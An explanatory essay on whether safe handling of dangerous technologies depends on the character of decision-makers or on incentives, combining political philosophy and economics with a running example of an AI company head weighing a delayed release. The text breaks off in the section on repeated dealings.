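# Character or incentives: what safe outcomes from powerful technologies can rest on

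## The question and what each answer claims

The debate over character and incentives is about what makes people act safely when they control something dangerous. Some writers trust only arrangements that would work even among selfish people, such as fines, inspections and divided powers. Others think these arrangements leave gaps, and that what happens in the gaps depends on the character of the person in charge. Political philosophers argued about this with regard to rulers and citizens long before modern technology, and economists and lawyers later took up the question for taxpayers, polluters and criminals. It now also applies to companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), where a few executives decide when a powerful system goes on sale.

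Suppose the head of an AI company has a new system ready, and releasing it will bring in a great deal of money. Two engineers on the testing team report that in a few runs the system behaved in a way they can't explain, and that the same behaviour in ordinary use could do serious harm. Investigating would take three months and may show that there is no problem. No customer, journalist or regulator can see the test results. The head has to decide whether to delay the release.

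### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about a case like this tend to mix three questions: what motivates people, whether it still motivates them under pressure, and what institutions should assume about them. Answering one of these questions does not settle the other two.

*Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2024) reviews about three decades of research and concludes that a large majority of people care in some way about what others get. In the dictator experiment, for example, one person receives a sum of money and may give any part of it to an anonymous stranger who has no say. A purely selfish person would give nothing, but people typically give around 20 percent.

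Pressure can change behaviour without changing motives. In the ultimatum experiment, a proposer offers a split of some money, and a responder can refuse, which leaves both with nothing. Responders reject low offers often enough that they end up with roughly 40 percent on average. When several responders compete for the same offer, refusals fall sharply and the proposer keeps most of the money. This can happen without anyone becoming greedier, because a fair-minded responder can't punish the proposer by refusing if a rival will accept. The head of the AI company could likewise be sincerely worried about strangers but convinced that a competitor will release something just as risky next month. Careless conduct in a race is therefore poor evidence that the racers don't care, and we can't safely infer from generosity in an experiment without competition that people would be careful in a race.

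What institutions should assume about people is a question about design. The eighteenth-century philosopher Hume, in *Of the Independency of Parliament*, endorsed the maxim that anyone planning a government must suppose every man a knave, while calling it "false in fact". He rightly saw no contradiction, since requiring two signatures on large bank transfers makes sense even where nearly every cashier is honest. The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan, in *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*, start from the point that nobody can compare sets of rules without some assumption about the people who will live under them, and they choose to assume self-interest. Bowles (2014), in *Nicolò Machiavelli and the Origins of Mechanism Design*, criticises the policies that grew out of this tradition but agrees that the assumption was never an empirical claim. Evidence that most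 executives are decent therefore doesn't refute it, though evidence that rules written for knaves make decent people behave worse would be a much more serious objection.

### Character, preferences and incentives

Moral character means a person's lasting dispositions to act well, even when it is against their interests and nobody is watching. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* entry describes a virtue as a disposition that "goes all the way down", unlike a habit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* entry explains that Aristotle thought virtue involved feeling as well as action. By that standard, a head who delays the release but resents doing so is less virtuous than one who delays willingly. Some psychologists, known as situationists, think circumstances explain behaviour better than stable traits do. *Virtues and vices* (Hurka, 2020) notes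 that these circumstances can seem trivial.

Economists work with a thinner notion. Social preferences are motives that weigh other people's outcomes, fairness or duty alongside one's own gain. In Fehr and Charness's formal definition, a person has them if that person's utility depends on the material payoff of at least one other person as well as on their own. One simple version, for somebody who is better off than the other party, is

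U = (1 − β) × own payoff + β × other's payoff

where β is the weight on the other person. A selfish person has a β of zero, and a negative β is spite. The formula describes how somebody ranks outcomes in a given choice. A claim about character is stronger, since it implies that the weight will still be there next year, in a different job, with more money at stake.

A knave, in Hume's sense, has "no other end, in all his actions, than private interest". So a knave is indifferent to the harm but doesn't want it. A knave who runs the AI company will delay the release whenever delay serves his interest.

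An incentive is a reward or penalty, in money, law, career or reputation, that changes what is in a person's interest to do. *Law Versus Morality as Regulators of Conduct* (Shavell 2002) uses the word more broadly, counting guilt and virtuous feelings as incentives alongside disapproval and praise. That definition suits a comparison of law and morality as ways of steering behaviour, but it would leave no dispute between character and incentives, because every motive would be an incentive. Under the narrower definition, guilt is part of character.

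The four kinds of incentive affect the head in different ways. Money comes from sales, and perhaps from a bonus tied to the release date. The law can impose fines, liability or prison, but only if somebody can prove what happened. Career incentives depend on whoever can hire, promote or dismiss the head, so a board that wants revenue can push the head towards release as easily as a cautious board can push against it. Reputation depends on what customers, investors and peers believe.

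Reputation needs to be divided further, because companies want it partly for the money it brings. A company that wants a name for reliable products so that it can sell more of them is following its own financial interest. Esteem is different. Frank and Pettit, in *Corporations in the Economy of Esteem*, use the word for the regard that people win by seeming to have good dispositions, and they argue that most of us want it even where it brings no material benefit. They cite a study of public washrooms in New York in which about 35 percent of women washed their hands when alone and nearly 80 percent did when somebody else was present, although that person could neither fine them nor offer them a job.

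Esteem falls between character and incentives. Like a fine, it comes from outside and depends on the act being seen. But observers grant it for what the act seems to reveal about the person, and they grant little for an obvious performance, so it rewards character or a very good imitation of it. *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2006) combines both in one model. People in the model act from intrinsic concern, for material reward and from a wish to look public-spirited, which grows stronger when the act is more visible. They may value reputation as a means to something else or for its own sake. In a second reading of the model, the audience is oneself, and the wish to look good comes close to conscience.

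### A simple model of the decision

A short inequality makes it easier to say where the camps differ. A person acts safely when

m + pF ≥ g

Here g is the private gain from cutting the corner, m is how much the person minds the harm, p is the chance of being caught, and F is the penalty for being caught. Since g, m and F are in the same units, m is the largest gain the person would give up to avoid doing the harm if there were no penalty.

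The pF part goes back to the economist Gary Becker. In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1974) treated an offence as a choice people make if they expect to gain more from it than from the alternatives. Becker's offenders differ from other people in their benefits and costs, but not necessarily in basic motivation. His account included law-abidingness only as part of a catch-all variable. In *The Law and Economics of Guilt and Shame*, Ayres, Bankman and Hemel (2025) make it explicit with an inequality very close to the one above. People in their model drop litter only if the benefit exceeds the guilt they would feel even if littering were legal, plus the extra guilt of breaking a law, plus the probability of detection times the fine.

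Suppose releasing now is worth 10 to the head (g = 10), the head's concern about the possible harm counts for 4 (m = 4), and a regulator would discover the suppressed doubt one time in five (p = 0.2). With a penalty of 20, the left side is 4 + 0.2 × 20 = 8, which is less than 10, so the head releases. If the penalty doubles to 40, the left side is 4 + 0.2 × 40 = 12, so the head waits.

The same penalties affect other people differently. A knave, with m = 0, releases even when F is 40, and waits only once F reaches 50. Someone with m = 10 waits without any penalty. The penalty of 20 changes the decision only for heads whose m is at least 6 and below 10. Ayres and colleagues find the same pattern in littering. They set the benefit at 3 and the extra guilt of lawbreaking at 1, and assume that nobody enforces the law. The law then changes behaviour only where prior guilt lies between 2 and 3.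 People with less guilt litter despite the law, and people with more would not litter even without it.

The calculations so far use a detection rate of one in five, which is high for a doubt that outsiders can't see. At one in a hundred, the head with m = 4 waits only if the penalty is at least 600, and the knave only if it is at least 1,000. As Bowles points out, penalties can't rise without limit, since a fine takes at most what a person owns. When p is close to zero, whether the head waits therefore depends almost entirely on m.

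But p depends on who is looking. The two engineers already know about the doubt, so for them detection is certain. If losing their respect would be a loss of 2 to the head, the full 2 is added, and with the weaker penalty the sum becomes 4 + 4 + 2 = 10, which is just enough. Ayres and colleagues distinguish shame, which people feel when others observe the wrong, from guilt, which they can feel when no one does. In the inequality, shame belongs with pF and guilt with m.

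Competition can change both sides of the comparison. If a rival's launch raises the value of releasing now from 10 to 15, even the penalty of 40 is no longer enough (12 against 15). A head who thinks the rival will cause the same harm anyway may also feel that waiting prevents very little, which lowers m.

### What the model leaves out

The inequality assumes that the head judges the danger correctly. Suppose the head puts a weight β of 0.1 on other people's losses, as in the earlier formula, and expects them to lose 36 from the release. Then m is 0.1 × 36 / 0.9 = 4. That expected loss of 36 might be a one-in-100 chance of a disaster with losses of 3,600. If the head misreads the tests and puts the chance at one in 400, m falls to 1 and the penalty of 40 is too small (1 + 8 = 9), even though the head cares about other people exactly as much as before. Good motives don't prevent honest mistakes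 like this, but they may make them rarer. Ayres and colleagues observe that the prospect of guilt can lead people to take more care.

Other errors are less innocent. Bénabou and Tirole describe an experiment by Jason Dana and colleagues in which people could choose not to learn how their decisions affected others. Many who had looked like altruists preferred not to know, and then chose selfishly. The head of the AI company could do the same by never ordering the second round of tests. This self-deception is a problem for everyone in the debate, because the head may sincerely report a high m, and a regulator who later opens the files will find nothing to punish.

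The model also treats m and F as independent, so that a bigger penalty can only help, but changing the penalty may also change m. An incentive can weaken a moral motive for the same behaviour, which is called crowding out. Bowles gives this interpretation of what happened at Israeli day-care centres, where more parents came late after the centres began to fine lateness. If raising F from 20 to 40 made the head see the release as a priced option rather than a wrong, and m fell from 4 to 1, the left side would be 1 + 8 = 9 and the larger penalty would fail. An incentive can also strengthen a moral motive, which economists call crowding in. A rule that convinced the head that the danger was real might raise m from 4 to 6, and then the original penalty of 20 would be enough.

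### The three positions

Those in the tradition of Hume and Machiavelli hold that institutions should make even purely self-interested people act safely. In the running case, they would raise p and F, or reduce g, until the head would wait even if m were zero.

Those who rely on character, a line of thought that goes back to Aristotle, think safety depends on having people in charge whose m is high enough that they wait even when no one is watching. They would put most of their effort into choosing such people, forming their character and keeping them that way.

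A third group wants institutions that use both character and incentives, with checks that restrain knaves where detection is feasible and preserve or strengthen everyone else's motives. They would judge any rule for the AI company by its effect on the sum m + pF.

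## The case for designing institutions as if everyone were selfish

Worst-case design means building an institution that works even if the people in it are knaves. The idea is about two thousand years older than Hume's maxim. In the third century BCE, the Chinese thinker Han Fei advised rulers in the *Han Feizi* to control their ministers with "two handles", punishment and favour. Ministers fear punishment and hope for favour, so a ruler who keeps hold of both doesn't need ministers who love him. Giving either handle away is dangerous. One duke let a minister hand out titles and grain, and the minister won a following and assassinated the duke.

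Han Fei opposed the Confucians, who wanted rulers to govern by benevolence. He objected partly because he thought there were hardly ten men of real integrity and hundreds of offices to fill. He argued that a ruler should rely on law, because relying on the occasional good man was like waiting for wood to straighten itself before making an arrow.

Machiavelli, in *Discourses on the first Ten (Books) of Titus Livius*, also tells anyone founding a republic to assume that all men are bad, and adds that their badness may stay hidden for years. While Rome's exiled royal family, the Tarquins, were alive, the nobles treated the common people well because they feared that the people would otherwise side with the Tarquins. Once the Tarquins were dead, the nobles turned on the people, and Rome had to create the tribunes, officials who protected the commoners, to restrain the nobles again. But Machiavelli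 thought law was unnecessary where a good custom works by itself.

Hume thought the maxim false as a description of people, so he needed a different argument for it. He argued that people are more honest in private life than in public life. Honour restrains individuals, but members of a party can count on their own side's approval for whatever helps the party, and they soon learn to ignore everybody else. Voting makes this worse, because if self-interest sways the majority, the whole assembly acts as if it had no public-spirited members. Farrant and Paganelli (2005), in *Are Two Knaves Better Than One?*, restate the point about honour in modern terms. When one of n members cheats, the whole group's reputation suffers, but the cheat bears only about 1/n of the loss. So Hume's maxim is mainly about what happens to ordinary people in groups, such as a company's management. In *That Politics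 May Be Reduced to a Science*, Hume also rejects the view that forms of government differ only in the character of those who govern.

In *The Federalist 51*, a 1788 essay defending the proposed American constitution, James Madison turned this idea into a method. He argued that the members of each branch of government should have the means to resist the other branches and a personal motive for doing so: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." They should also have as little say as possible in appointing members of the other branches, and they shouldn't depend on those branches for their pay.

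Immanuel Kant went further a few years later. In *Of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace*, a supplement to his essay *Perpetual Peace*, he wrote that even "a race of devils" could solve the problem of organising a state, if they were intelligent. Each devil needs general laws in order to survive but secretly wants to be exempt from them. A well-made constitution sets these wishes against each other, so that the devils behave in public as if they didn't have them. This makes them good citizens even if they are no more moral than before. Kant cared about moral improvement, but he expected a good constitution to lead to it, rather than the reverse.

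### One failure can be enough

Even if nearly everyone in charge of a dangerous technology is careful, that may not be enough when there are many of them and any one can cause a disaster alone. If each of five AI developers independently has a 95 percent chance of acting safely, the chance that at least one fails is about 23 percent (1 − 0.95⁵). With twenty developers, it is about 64 percent. To reduce it to 5 percent, each of the twenty would have to be about 99.7 percent reliable. It is hard to see how anybody could select executives to that standard, or know that they had succeeded.

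Real developers compete in the same market and watch each other, so their failures aren't independent. Suppose that in nine years out of ten, which are calm, each developer avoids failure with probability 0.99, but in the tenth a race lowers that probability to 0.59. The average is still 0.95. Because failures now cluster in the race years, the chance that at least one of five developers fails in a given year falls from 23 to about 14 percent, but the chance that all five fail in the same year rises from about one in three million to about one in 860. This clustering reduces the risk of catastrophe if a single careless release is enough to cause one, but greatly increases it if the world could cope with one careless developer and not with five.

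Contagion is worse than either, because if the first developer to cut corners leads the rest to do the same, 23 percent becomes the chance that they all fail. In *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*, a chapter of *The Reason of Rules*, Brennan and Buchanan describe a similar case. One person treats ten others generously, and most of them respond in kind until they notice that a single defector is doing better than they are. Their sense of fairness may then lead them to stop as well.

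The arithmetic changes when people have to agree before anything can happen. Suppose five people, each 95 percent reliable, sit on a board that can release a system only by majority vote. The board fails only if at least three of them fail together, and if their failures are independent, the chance of that is about 0.1 percent. This is a good reason to divide the power over a single decision rather than give more people the power to act alone. Correlated failures weaken this protection too. With the calm years and the race year from the earlier example, the board's failure rate rises above 3 percent. Hume's party members, who approve of whatever their own side does, are an extreme case of such correlation.

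None of this shows that incentives are more reliable than character, because a penalty that works 95 percent of the time gives the same risks of 23 and 64 percent. Adding a second safeguard helps if it fails for different reasons. If inspectors independently stopped nine lapses out of ten, the risk with twenty developers would fall from 64 to about 10 percent. The argument is also much weaker for harms that add up gradually, like litter, because the average person's conduct matters more than the worst person's.

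### Character is hard to see from outside

Han Fei thought it was hopeless to try to identify careless people in advance and keep them out. His example was Confucius, who accepted one disciple for his gentlemanly appearance and another for his eloquence, and had to admit that he was wrong about both. Han Fei proposed testing officials by their results instead, as one judges a sword by what it cuts.

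Judging people by a trial period or a past record is sensible for competence but less so for integrity. A trial shows how somebody behaves under its own conditions, and Machiavelli's nobles would have passed such a test while the Tarquins were alive. Similarly, an executive with a clean record may never have had a really tempting chance to do wrong.

Looking for virtue also gives people a reason to fake it. Han Fei tells of a king who liked slim waists, and soon many of his people were starving themselves. Another king admired worthy men, so his minister Zizhi insisted that he would refuse the throne if anyone offered it. The king offered it, Zizhi accepted, and the king died in the chaos that followed. Han Fei advised rulers to hide what they admire.

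It is just as easy to wrongly infer bad character from bad conduct. Villarreal-Diaz (2019), in *Corruption, Character, and Institutions*, imagines a driver who runs a red light in Mexico City and pays the police officer the equivalent of twenty dollars to avoid a fine. When she runs a red light in San Antonio, Texas, she doesn't even consider a bribe, though her character is the same. The example illustrates a distinction that economists make about corrupt officials. A post may attract people who were already dishonest (adverse selection), or it may tempt people who were honest when they arrived (moral hazard). The bribe looks the same in either case. Villarreal-Diaz thinks anticorruption policy concentrates too much on keeping bad people out, and would prefer rules that "economize on virtue" by needing fewer virtuous people to work. He doesn't deny that character matters too.

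Uncertainty about other people can also make decent people behave badly. Brennan and Buchanan take this idea from Thomas Hobbes, who said that even if the wicked are a minority, the righteous must guard against everyone because they can't tell who is who. In their example, two people each choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Cheating a cooperator gains you only one dollar, but cooperating with a cheat costs you twenty. Somebody who values another person's dollar at ten cents will cooperate with a person they know to be the same, but will cooperate with a stranger only if about 90 percent of people are like that. In a population that is 80 percent decent, everybody cheats. The threshold would be lower if being cheated cost less, so the 90 percent isn't a general finding.

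On this account, rules for knaves exist partly to benefit good people, who can safely cooperate once they know that nobody will exploit them. I think this is the most attractive version of the worst-case view, even for someone with a high opinion of human nature.

### What honest people lose

In an example from Brennan and Buchanan, a homeowner hires a builder with an excellent reputation but still has a lawyer write the contract as though the builder were a rogue. An honest builder loses very little by signing it. Likewise, the head of an AI company who would never hide test results loses nothing from a fine for hiding them, apart from the risk of being wrongly accused.

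This works for penalties on acts that decent people wouldn't commit anyway, but not for rules that remove discretion, because those bind everyone. Farrant and Paganelli write that if people are angels, rules for knaves are either unnecessary or, where they bind, cause some loss of efficiency. They recount that Buchanan asked Richard Musgrave, an economist who had more faith in public officials, whether he wouldn't want a muzzle on a pet tiger in case it bit somebody. Musgrave replied that he might want the tiger to eat the grass. Brennan and Buchanan concede that a constitutional ban on budget deficits might sometimes stop well-meaning politicians from stabilising the economy.

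Han Fei accepted this drawback more readily than anyone. He tells of a marquis who got drunk and fell asleep. The keeper of the royal hat saw that he was cold and laid a robe over him. When the marquis woke up, he punished the keeper of the robe for neglecting his duty and the keeper of the hat for exceeding his. Han Fei approves because he thinks officials who stray into each other's duties are a greater danger to a ruler than the cold. That may have been true in a court full of assassins, but it would be a terrible rule for a laboratory, where anyone who notices a danger should speak up even if it is somebody else's job.

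How much loss is acceptable depends on the stakes. Suppose a rule delays every release by three months, when 5 heads in 100 are careless and the other 95 would have delayed whenever it was necessary. A pointless delay does the public harm c, and a careless release does expected harm H, which the delay would prevent. If each of the 95 is delayed pointlessly, the rule is worth having when 5H is greater than 95c, so H must be more than 19 times c. H would be far too low for a photo-editing app, but could easily be high enough for a system that might help somebody start an epidemic. If only 1 head in 100 were careless, H would have to be more than 99 times c. So whether a rule is worthwhile still depends on facts about character, even if we draft it with knaves in mind. Brennan and Buchanan agree that the exercise matters less if people are naturally considerate in nearly everything they do.

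The calculation also assumes that the 95 careful heads stay careful under the rule. Some critics say that rules designed for selfish people make people selfish. If they are right, the rule has a larger downside than the calculation shows.

### Losses from misplaced trust

Brennan and Buchanan argue that the designer of an institution should not assume that people are as good as they are on average, because bad behaviour does more harm than equally unusual good behaviour does good. Their example is monopoly. A monopolist can raise the price by producing less than a competitive market would, and the loss to society grows with the square of the shortfall in output. Suppose that half of all monopolists are selfish and produce 10 units too little, while the other half are public-spirited and produce the right amount. If we measure the loss as the shortfall squared, a designer who plans for the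 average shortfall of 5 expects a loss of 25. The actual average loss is half of 100, or 50.

The designer should therefore assume that people are somewhat worse than they are, even without being averse to risk. But this assumption is milder than Hume's maxim, which treats everyone as a knave. In this example, a loss of 50 corresponds to a shortfall of about 7, so the designer should assume a monopolist about 70 percent as bad as a knave. If only one monopolist in ten were selfish, the average loss would be 10, and the designer should assume a shortfall of about 3.

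Planning for a full knave when knaves are rare makes sense only if harm rises much more steeply with the shortfall. If harm rose with the tenth power of the shortfall, the right assumption would be about 8 even if only one person in ten were a knave. Some technologies may be like that. A laboratory that handles dangerous viruses can have many small lapses that do no harm, and then one large lapse that kills thousands of people. So the argument is stronger for pathogens than for the taxes and budgets that Brennan and Buchanan mostly had in mind.

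It also assumes that there isn't much to gain from unusually good people. That is reasonable for a monopolist, who can't do better than the competitive output, but less obvious for an official who could prevent a disaster if the rules left room to act. Kogelmann (2015), in *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Choice*, rejects the argument from rising costs along with the other standard defences of assuming self-interest. That seems too harsh to me for high-stakes cases, though the monopoly example isn't enough to establish the maxim.

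### Can knaves check knaves?

The economist Gordon Tullock, whom Farrant and Paganelli quote, thought it naïve to expect constitutional provisions to bind a government, because something must enforce them and nothing binds the enforcer. Farrant and Paganelli use this argument against Buchanan. Muzzles, fences and railings work whatever the motives of the people around them, but a constitutional limit works only if somebody chooses to apply it. Enforcement burdens the enforcer and benefits everybody, so a knave will leave it to others. A knave also wouldn't agree to be constrained, or write fair rules when unfair ones would benefit him more. Farrant and Paganelli conclude that Buchanan relies on angels to write and enforce the constitution. They point out that he and Brennan hoped for a new "civic religion" of scepticism about politics, which sounds like a hope for better citizens.

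Farrant and Paganelli think Hume avoids the problem. The British constitution he admired came out of centuries of bargaining between rivals, not from anyone's design. The House of Commons could have taken all power for itself, but the king had well-paid offices to give away, and many members did better by supporting him than by helping the House take over. Their selfishness thus held back the House's. Farrant and Paganelli admit that such checks sometimes fail, as they did when Oliver Cromwell took power.

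But Hume's own argument also relies on some members of the House being honest. He writes that the offices the crown can hand out will let it command the House "when assisted by the honest and disinterested part of the house". Madison likewise calls dependence on the people the "primary" control on government and describes his own devices as "auxiliary precautions". Kant says that the problem of organizing a state for devils must have a solution, but he doesn't give a design. His devils also reform only their public conduct, which is little help with a test result that nobody outside the company has seen.

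Han Fei's system has no check on the ruler. Pines, in *Submerged by Absolute Power*, describes a scholarly dispute over whether the "public interest" in Han Fei's book means anything more than the ruler's interest. The ruler must also hide every like and dislike and never let a favourite hand out rewards. Few people have that much self-control, so the system still depends on the ruler's character.

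Selfish people may also find it more profitable to collude than to check each other. Villarreal-Diaz describes an honest police officer whose superiors demand a quota of bribes. More monitoring won't help if the people who receive the reports are taking a share. Transparency rules can make corruption worse, because a dishonest inspector can then charge for ignoring violations.

Checks between selfish people seem to work best when rivals gain by exposing each other and can't easily agree to split the profits. Madison's solution was a large republic, with so many separate interests that a majority would seldom unite for an unjust purpose. Twenty developers of a dangerous technology would likewise find it harder to collude than five, but by the earlier arithmetic they are much more likely to include a reckless one. One solution is to have many people monitor the technology and give only a few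 the power to release it. The monitors would still need to see the test results and have rules that cover whatever they find, though no set of rules covers everything.

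## The case that character must carry the load

Confucius thought that punishment teaches people to avoid getting caught, which he considered a worse fault than gaps in the rules. In passage 2.3 of *The Analects of Confucius* (Eno, 2015), a collection of his sayings, he warns that if rulers rely on policies and punishments, "the people will evade them and have no shame". If rulers lead by virtue and ritual instead, he says, people will feel shame and do what their roles require. In the inequality m + pF ≥ g, punishment gives people a reason to lower p, the chance of being caught, but does not raise m, the weight they put on the harm. The shame Confucius meant must also restrain people when nobody is watching, so it counts toward m.

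Scholars disagree about how far Confucius meant to reject law. Li (2023), in *Rereading Analects 2.3*, reports that many read the passage as a general judgement on the rule of law, but favours a narrower reading, on which it is about using force to make people moral. A Confucian who accepts the narrower reading could support a fine for hiding test results and still deny that the fine would make anyone honest.

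Aristotle thought lawmakers should make citizens good by forming habits in them. In *Book 2* of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he argues that we become just by doing just things, as builders learn to build by building, and that good governments differ from bad ones in how well they form these habits. But he also thought punishment was necessary. In *Book 10*, he says that most people obey fear rather than a sense of shame. Confucius worried that punishment would leave people without shame, but Aristotle thought most people had little to begin with. He also says that argument can hardly reform people once their traits have set, so the law must regulate their upbringing and their adult lives, by compulsion if necessary.

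James Madison relied on character too, despite the checks and balances he defended in *Federalist* no. 51. In *Federalist* no. 55, he answered critics who feared that a House of Representatives with only sixty-five members would betray the public. He pointed partly to incentives, such as elections every two years and state legislatures with many reasons to keep watch. But he also pointed to the Congress that had run the Revolutionary War, which was smaller, met in secret and didn't answer to the citizens at large, yet had not betrayed their trust. If people were as bad as the critics supposed, he wrote, there would not be "sufficient virtue among men for self-government", and only despotism could stop them from destroying each other.

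Four months later, at Virginia's ratifying convention, Madison said he was relying on the virtue of the voters, who would have to choose good representatives. The people who might suffer from an AI system don't elect the head of the company that makes it. Madison's argument therefore supports trusting the head of the company only if whoever appoints that person is honest and a good judge of character.

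### What contracts and laws leave out

The economist Samuel Bowles gives this tradition a modern form in *Machiavelli's Mistake*, a 2014 draft of his book *The Moral Economy*. He begins with the conditions under which character would be unnecessary. A contract is complete if it puts an enforceable price on everything about an exchange that matters to anybody, including bystanders. If all contracts were complete and all markets competitive, selfish people would reach a Pareto-efficient outcome, meaning that nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse.

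Real contracts fall far short of this. No employer can write an enforceable contract that makes somebody work hard and well, because effort is hard to see and even harder to prove. A lender can forbid reckless investments, but the clause is worth little once the borrower is broke. Bowles concludes that labour and credit markets work as well as they do partly because many people are conscientious, tell the truth and keep promises. Brookings' *More virtuous than we think*, a review of the published book, gives the example of doctors. Patients can't accurately judge a doctor's skill or insure themselves against every possible error, so they have to trust somebody.

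Laws have the same gaps. A regulator could require AI companies to report any test in which a system gives instructions for making a weapon, but the two engineers in the running case may have seen something nobody foresaw when the regulator wrote the rule. A broader duty to report "any sign of serious danger" would cover it, but somebody would have to decide what counts as a sign, and at first only the engineers and the head of the company could do that. A court could overrule them later, but only if it learned about the test.

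The legal scholar Lynn Stout made a similar argument about law in general in *Cultivating Conscience* (2011). She argued against the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who told students in 1897 that to know the law they must look at it as "a bad man" would, caring only about what it could do to him. Stout thought this ignored much of why law works. Accident law requires people to take reasonable care, but many victims never sue or can't prove who was at fault, so the expected penalty is often too small to make a selfish person careful. Most people are fairly careful with strangers anyway, and Stout gave conscience much of the credit. On her account, the law can leave a great deal unenforced because so many people comply unselfishly. Some of that care has selfish explanations, though, since a driver who hits a pedestrian may also wreck the car.

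Economists have studied for decades whether cleverer incentives could fill the gaps. Their field, mechanism design, looks for rules that lead even selfish people with private information to a good result. Bowles discusses a team of software engineers whose manager can see what the team produces but not how hard anyone works. If ten engineers share the proceeds equally, one whose extra effort brings in 100 receives only 10 of it, so selfish engineers will do too little.

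The mechanism designer's solution is to pay every engineer the value of the team's whole output, minus a fixed sum. If the team normally produces 1,000 and the fixed sum is 900, each engineer gets 100, and anyone who adds 100 to the output earns 100 more. But if bad luck reduces output to 800, each engineer owes the company 100, as much as they normally earn, so hardly anybody who wasn't rich would sign such a contract.

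Bowles thinks the problem is general and calls it the liberal trilemma. When people have private information, no set of rules can in general be efficient, voluntary and neutral about people's motives at once. Suppose a seller would accept 40 for something and a buyer would pay 60. Each has a reason to bluff, so the seller asks for 55, the buyer offers 50, and they walk away from a deal worth 20 to them together. A scheme that forced both to take part could prevent this, as could both being honest about what they would accept or pay.

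This result is less damaging to the worst-case view than it looks, at least for safety. It implies that free and selfish people will waste some opportunities, but not that they will cause a disaster. A government that licenses a dangerous technology can accept some waste. It can also make inspection a condition of the licence, so that a developer can refuse only by leaving the industry, and losing that developer might not matter much. The harder problem is that developers have private information, and inspectors can't ask about a test they don't know exists.

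### Who makes the enforcer enforce?

Tullock's problem, that nothing binds the enforcer, remains even when a rule names the dangerous act. Suppose an inspector could find the hidden test result but would lose 3 in time and trouble by pursuing the company. If a supervisor checks half of the inspector's cases and imposes a penalty of 10 for neglect, the expected penalty for neglect is 5, so even a selfish inspector does the work.

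But checking lowers the supervisor's payoff by 2, and nobody checks the supervisor, so a selfish one will stop. The inspector will notice and stop too, and then the head of the company has nothing to fear from either of them. Appointing a minister to watch the supervisor leaves the same problem, because nobody watches the minister.

Bowles discusses a theorem by Becker about a family with a selfish child, the "rotten kid". If the head of the family cares about everyone and controls the money, the head can adjust what each member receives so that even the rotten kid acts as if the whole family's welfare mattered. Later work showed that this happens only in special cases, and even then the scheme needs an altruist at the top. Bowles adds that later economists, not Machiavelli, made the mistake of treating good incentives as a substitute for good citizens. Machiavelli thought that good customs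 need laws to maintain them and that people won't observe the laws without good customs.

The inspection example shows how little character may be needed to stop the regress. If the supervisor puts the discomfort of neglecting the job at just over 2, the chain works even if the inspector and the head are both knaves. It may be easier to find a supervisor who will give up 2 than an executive who will give up 10. But because the chain depends on the supervisor, the company has an obvious person to bribe. Even a supervisor who puts that discomfort at 4 would accept a bribe of 3 to stop checking, which the company can easily afford if the release is worth 10.

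### Paying for speed when nobody can measure care

An incentive can also do harm when it works as intended. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with the dispute over paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Critics expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and anything else the tests didn't measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom model a worker who divides limited attention between tasks, and they find conditions under which the critics are right.

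One of the company's test engineers can divide attention between speed and care. The company can count the finished tests but can't tell how thorough they were. Suppose the engineer is happy to supply 8 units of attention for a fixed salary, and that supplying any other total, t, has a personal cost of (t − 8)²/2. The work is worth the units spent on speed multiplied by the units spent on care, so tests done with no care are worth nothing.

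On a fixed salary, the engineer supplies 8 units of attention and doesn't mind how to divide them. The company asks for 4 units each of speed and care, and the work is worth 4 × 4 = 16. Suppose the company adds a bonus of 2 for every unit of speed. Moving a unit of attention from care to speed then earns the engineer 2 and takes no extra effort, so the engineer moves all of it. The engineer also raises total attention to 10, the point where the bonus no longer makes up for the strain of further effort. The work is now worth 10 × 0 = 0. A bonus of 0.1 would also reduce care to zero. The company therefore does best in this example by paying no bonus, even though speed is valuable and the company can measure it perfectly.

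The fixed salary is still a poor substitute for measuring care. If the company could measure both, it would pay 8 for each unit of either, and the engineer would supply 8 of each. The work would be worth 64 and cost the engineer 32, for a net gain of 32, twice what the salary achieves.

The result is less extreme if an extra unit of speed uses up less than a whole unit of care. Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a formula for this case, and when the company measures speed exactly, it reduces to

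best bonus = value of speed − (value of care × care displaced)

where the values are for one more unit of each, and the last term is how much care the engineer gives up for one more unit of speed. If speed is worth 10, care is worth 12, and each unit of speed displaces half a unit of care, the best bonus is 10 − 6 = 4. If care is worth 20, the best bonus is zero, and if care is worth more than that, the company should pay its engineers to slow down. An AI company will probably put too low a value on care when it does this calculation, because strangers would bear much of the harm from a missed fault. If care is worth 12 to the company and 20 to everyone together, the company will pay a bonus of 4 when the public would be better off with none.

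Holmstrom and Milgrom also cite fast-food chains. Managers of restaurants owned by the chain typically received no explicit incentive pay, while franchisees, who owned nearly identical restaurants, kept at least 90 percent of their sales revenue after royalties. In their model, this is because a restaurant's lasting value is hard to measure. An owner looks after it anyway, but a manager on commission might run it down. Ownership wouldn't solve the problem in AI, because a company's owner suffers from damage to the company but not from most of the damage to strangers.

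The fixed salary works only because the engineer would supply 8 units of attention without a bonus. If that number were zero, the salary would buy no attention. Holmstrom and Milgrom explicitly assume some unpaid motivation of this kind, but it needn't be moral. Their worker enjoys working up to a point and is willing to follow instructions about what to work on, so a knave who liked testing software would do just as well. The same worker would also skip the safety checks if the boss asked. The running case needs an engineer who would object, and paying a salary doesn't ensure that the engineer would.

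Their remedy is to divide up the jobs. A firm can put easily measured tasks into one job and pay for results, and put the rest into another job with a weaker incentive or none. An AI company could pay its sales staff by commission and its testers by salary. This would stop the commission from distracting the testers, but somebody would still have to weigh the testers' doubts against the sales.

### Enforcement without virtue

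Those who favour incentives have a good reply to much of this. Selfish people often keep their word because they expect to deal with each other again, as Adam Smith argued about merchants. Suppose a customer's trust is worth 2 a year to a firm, and each year there is a 90 percent chance that the relationship continues for another year. The expected value of the future business is 2 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 18. A firm that could gain 10 by cheating the customer once would be foolish to do it, even if its owner had no scruples.

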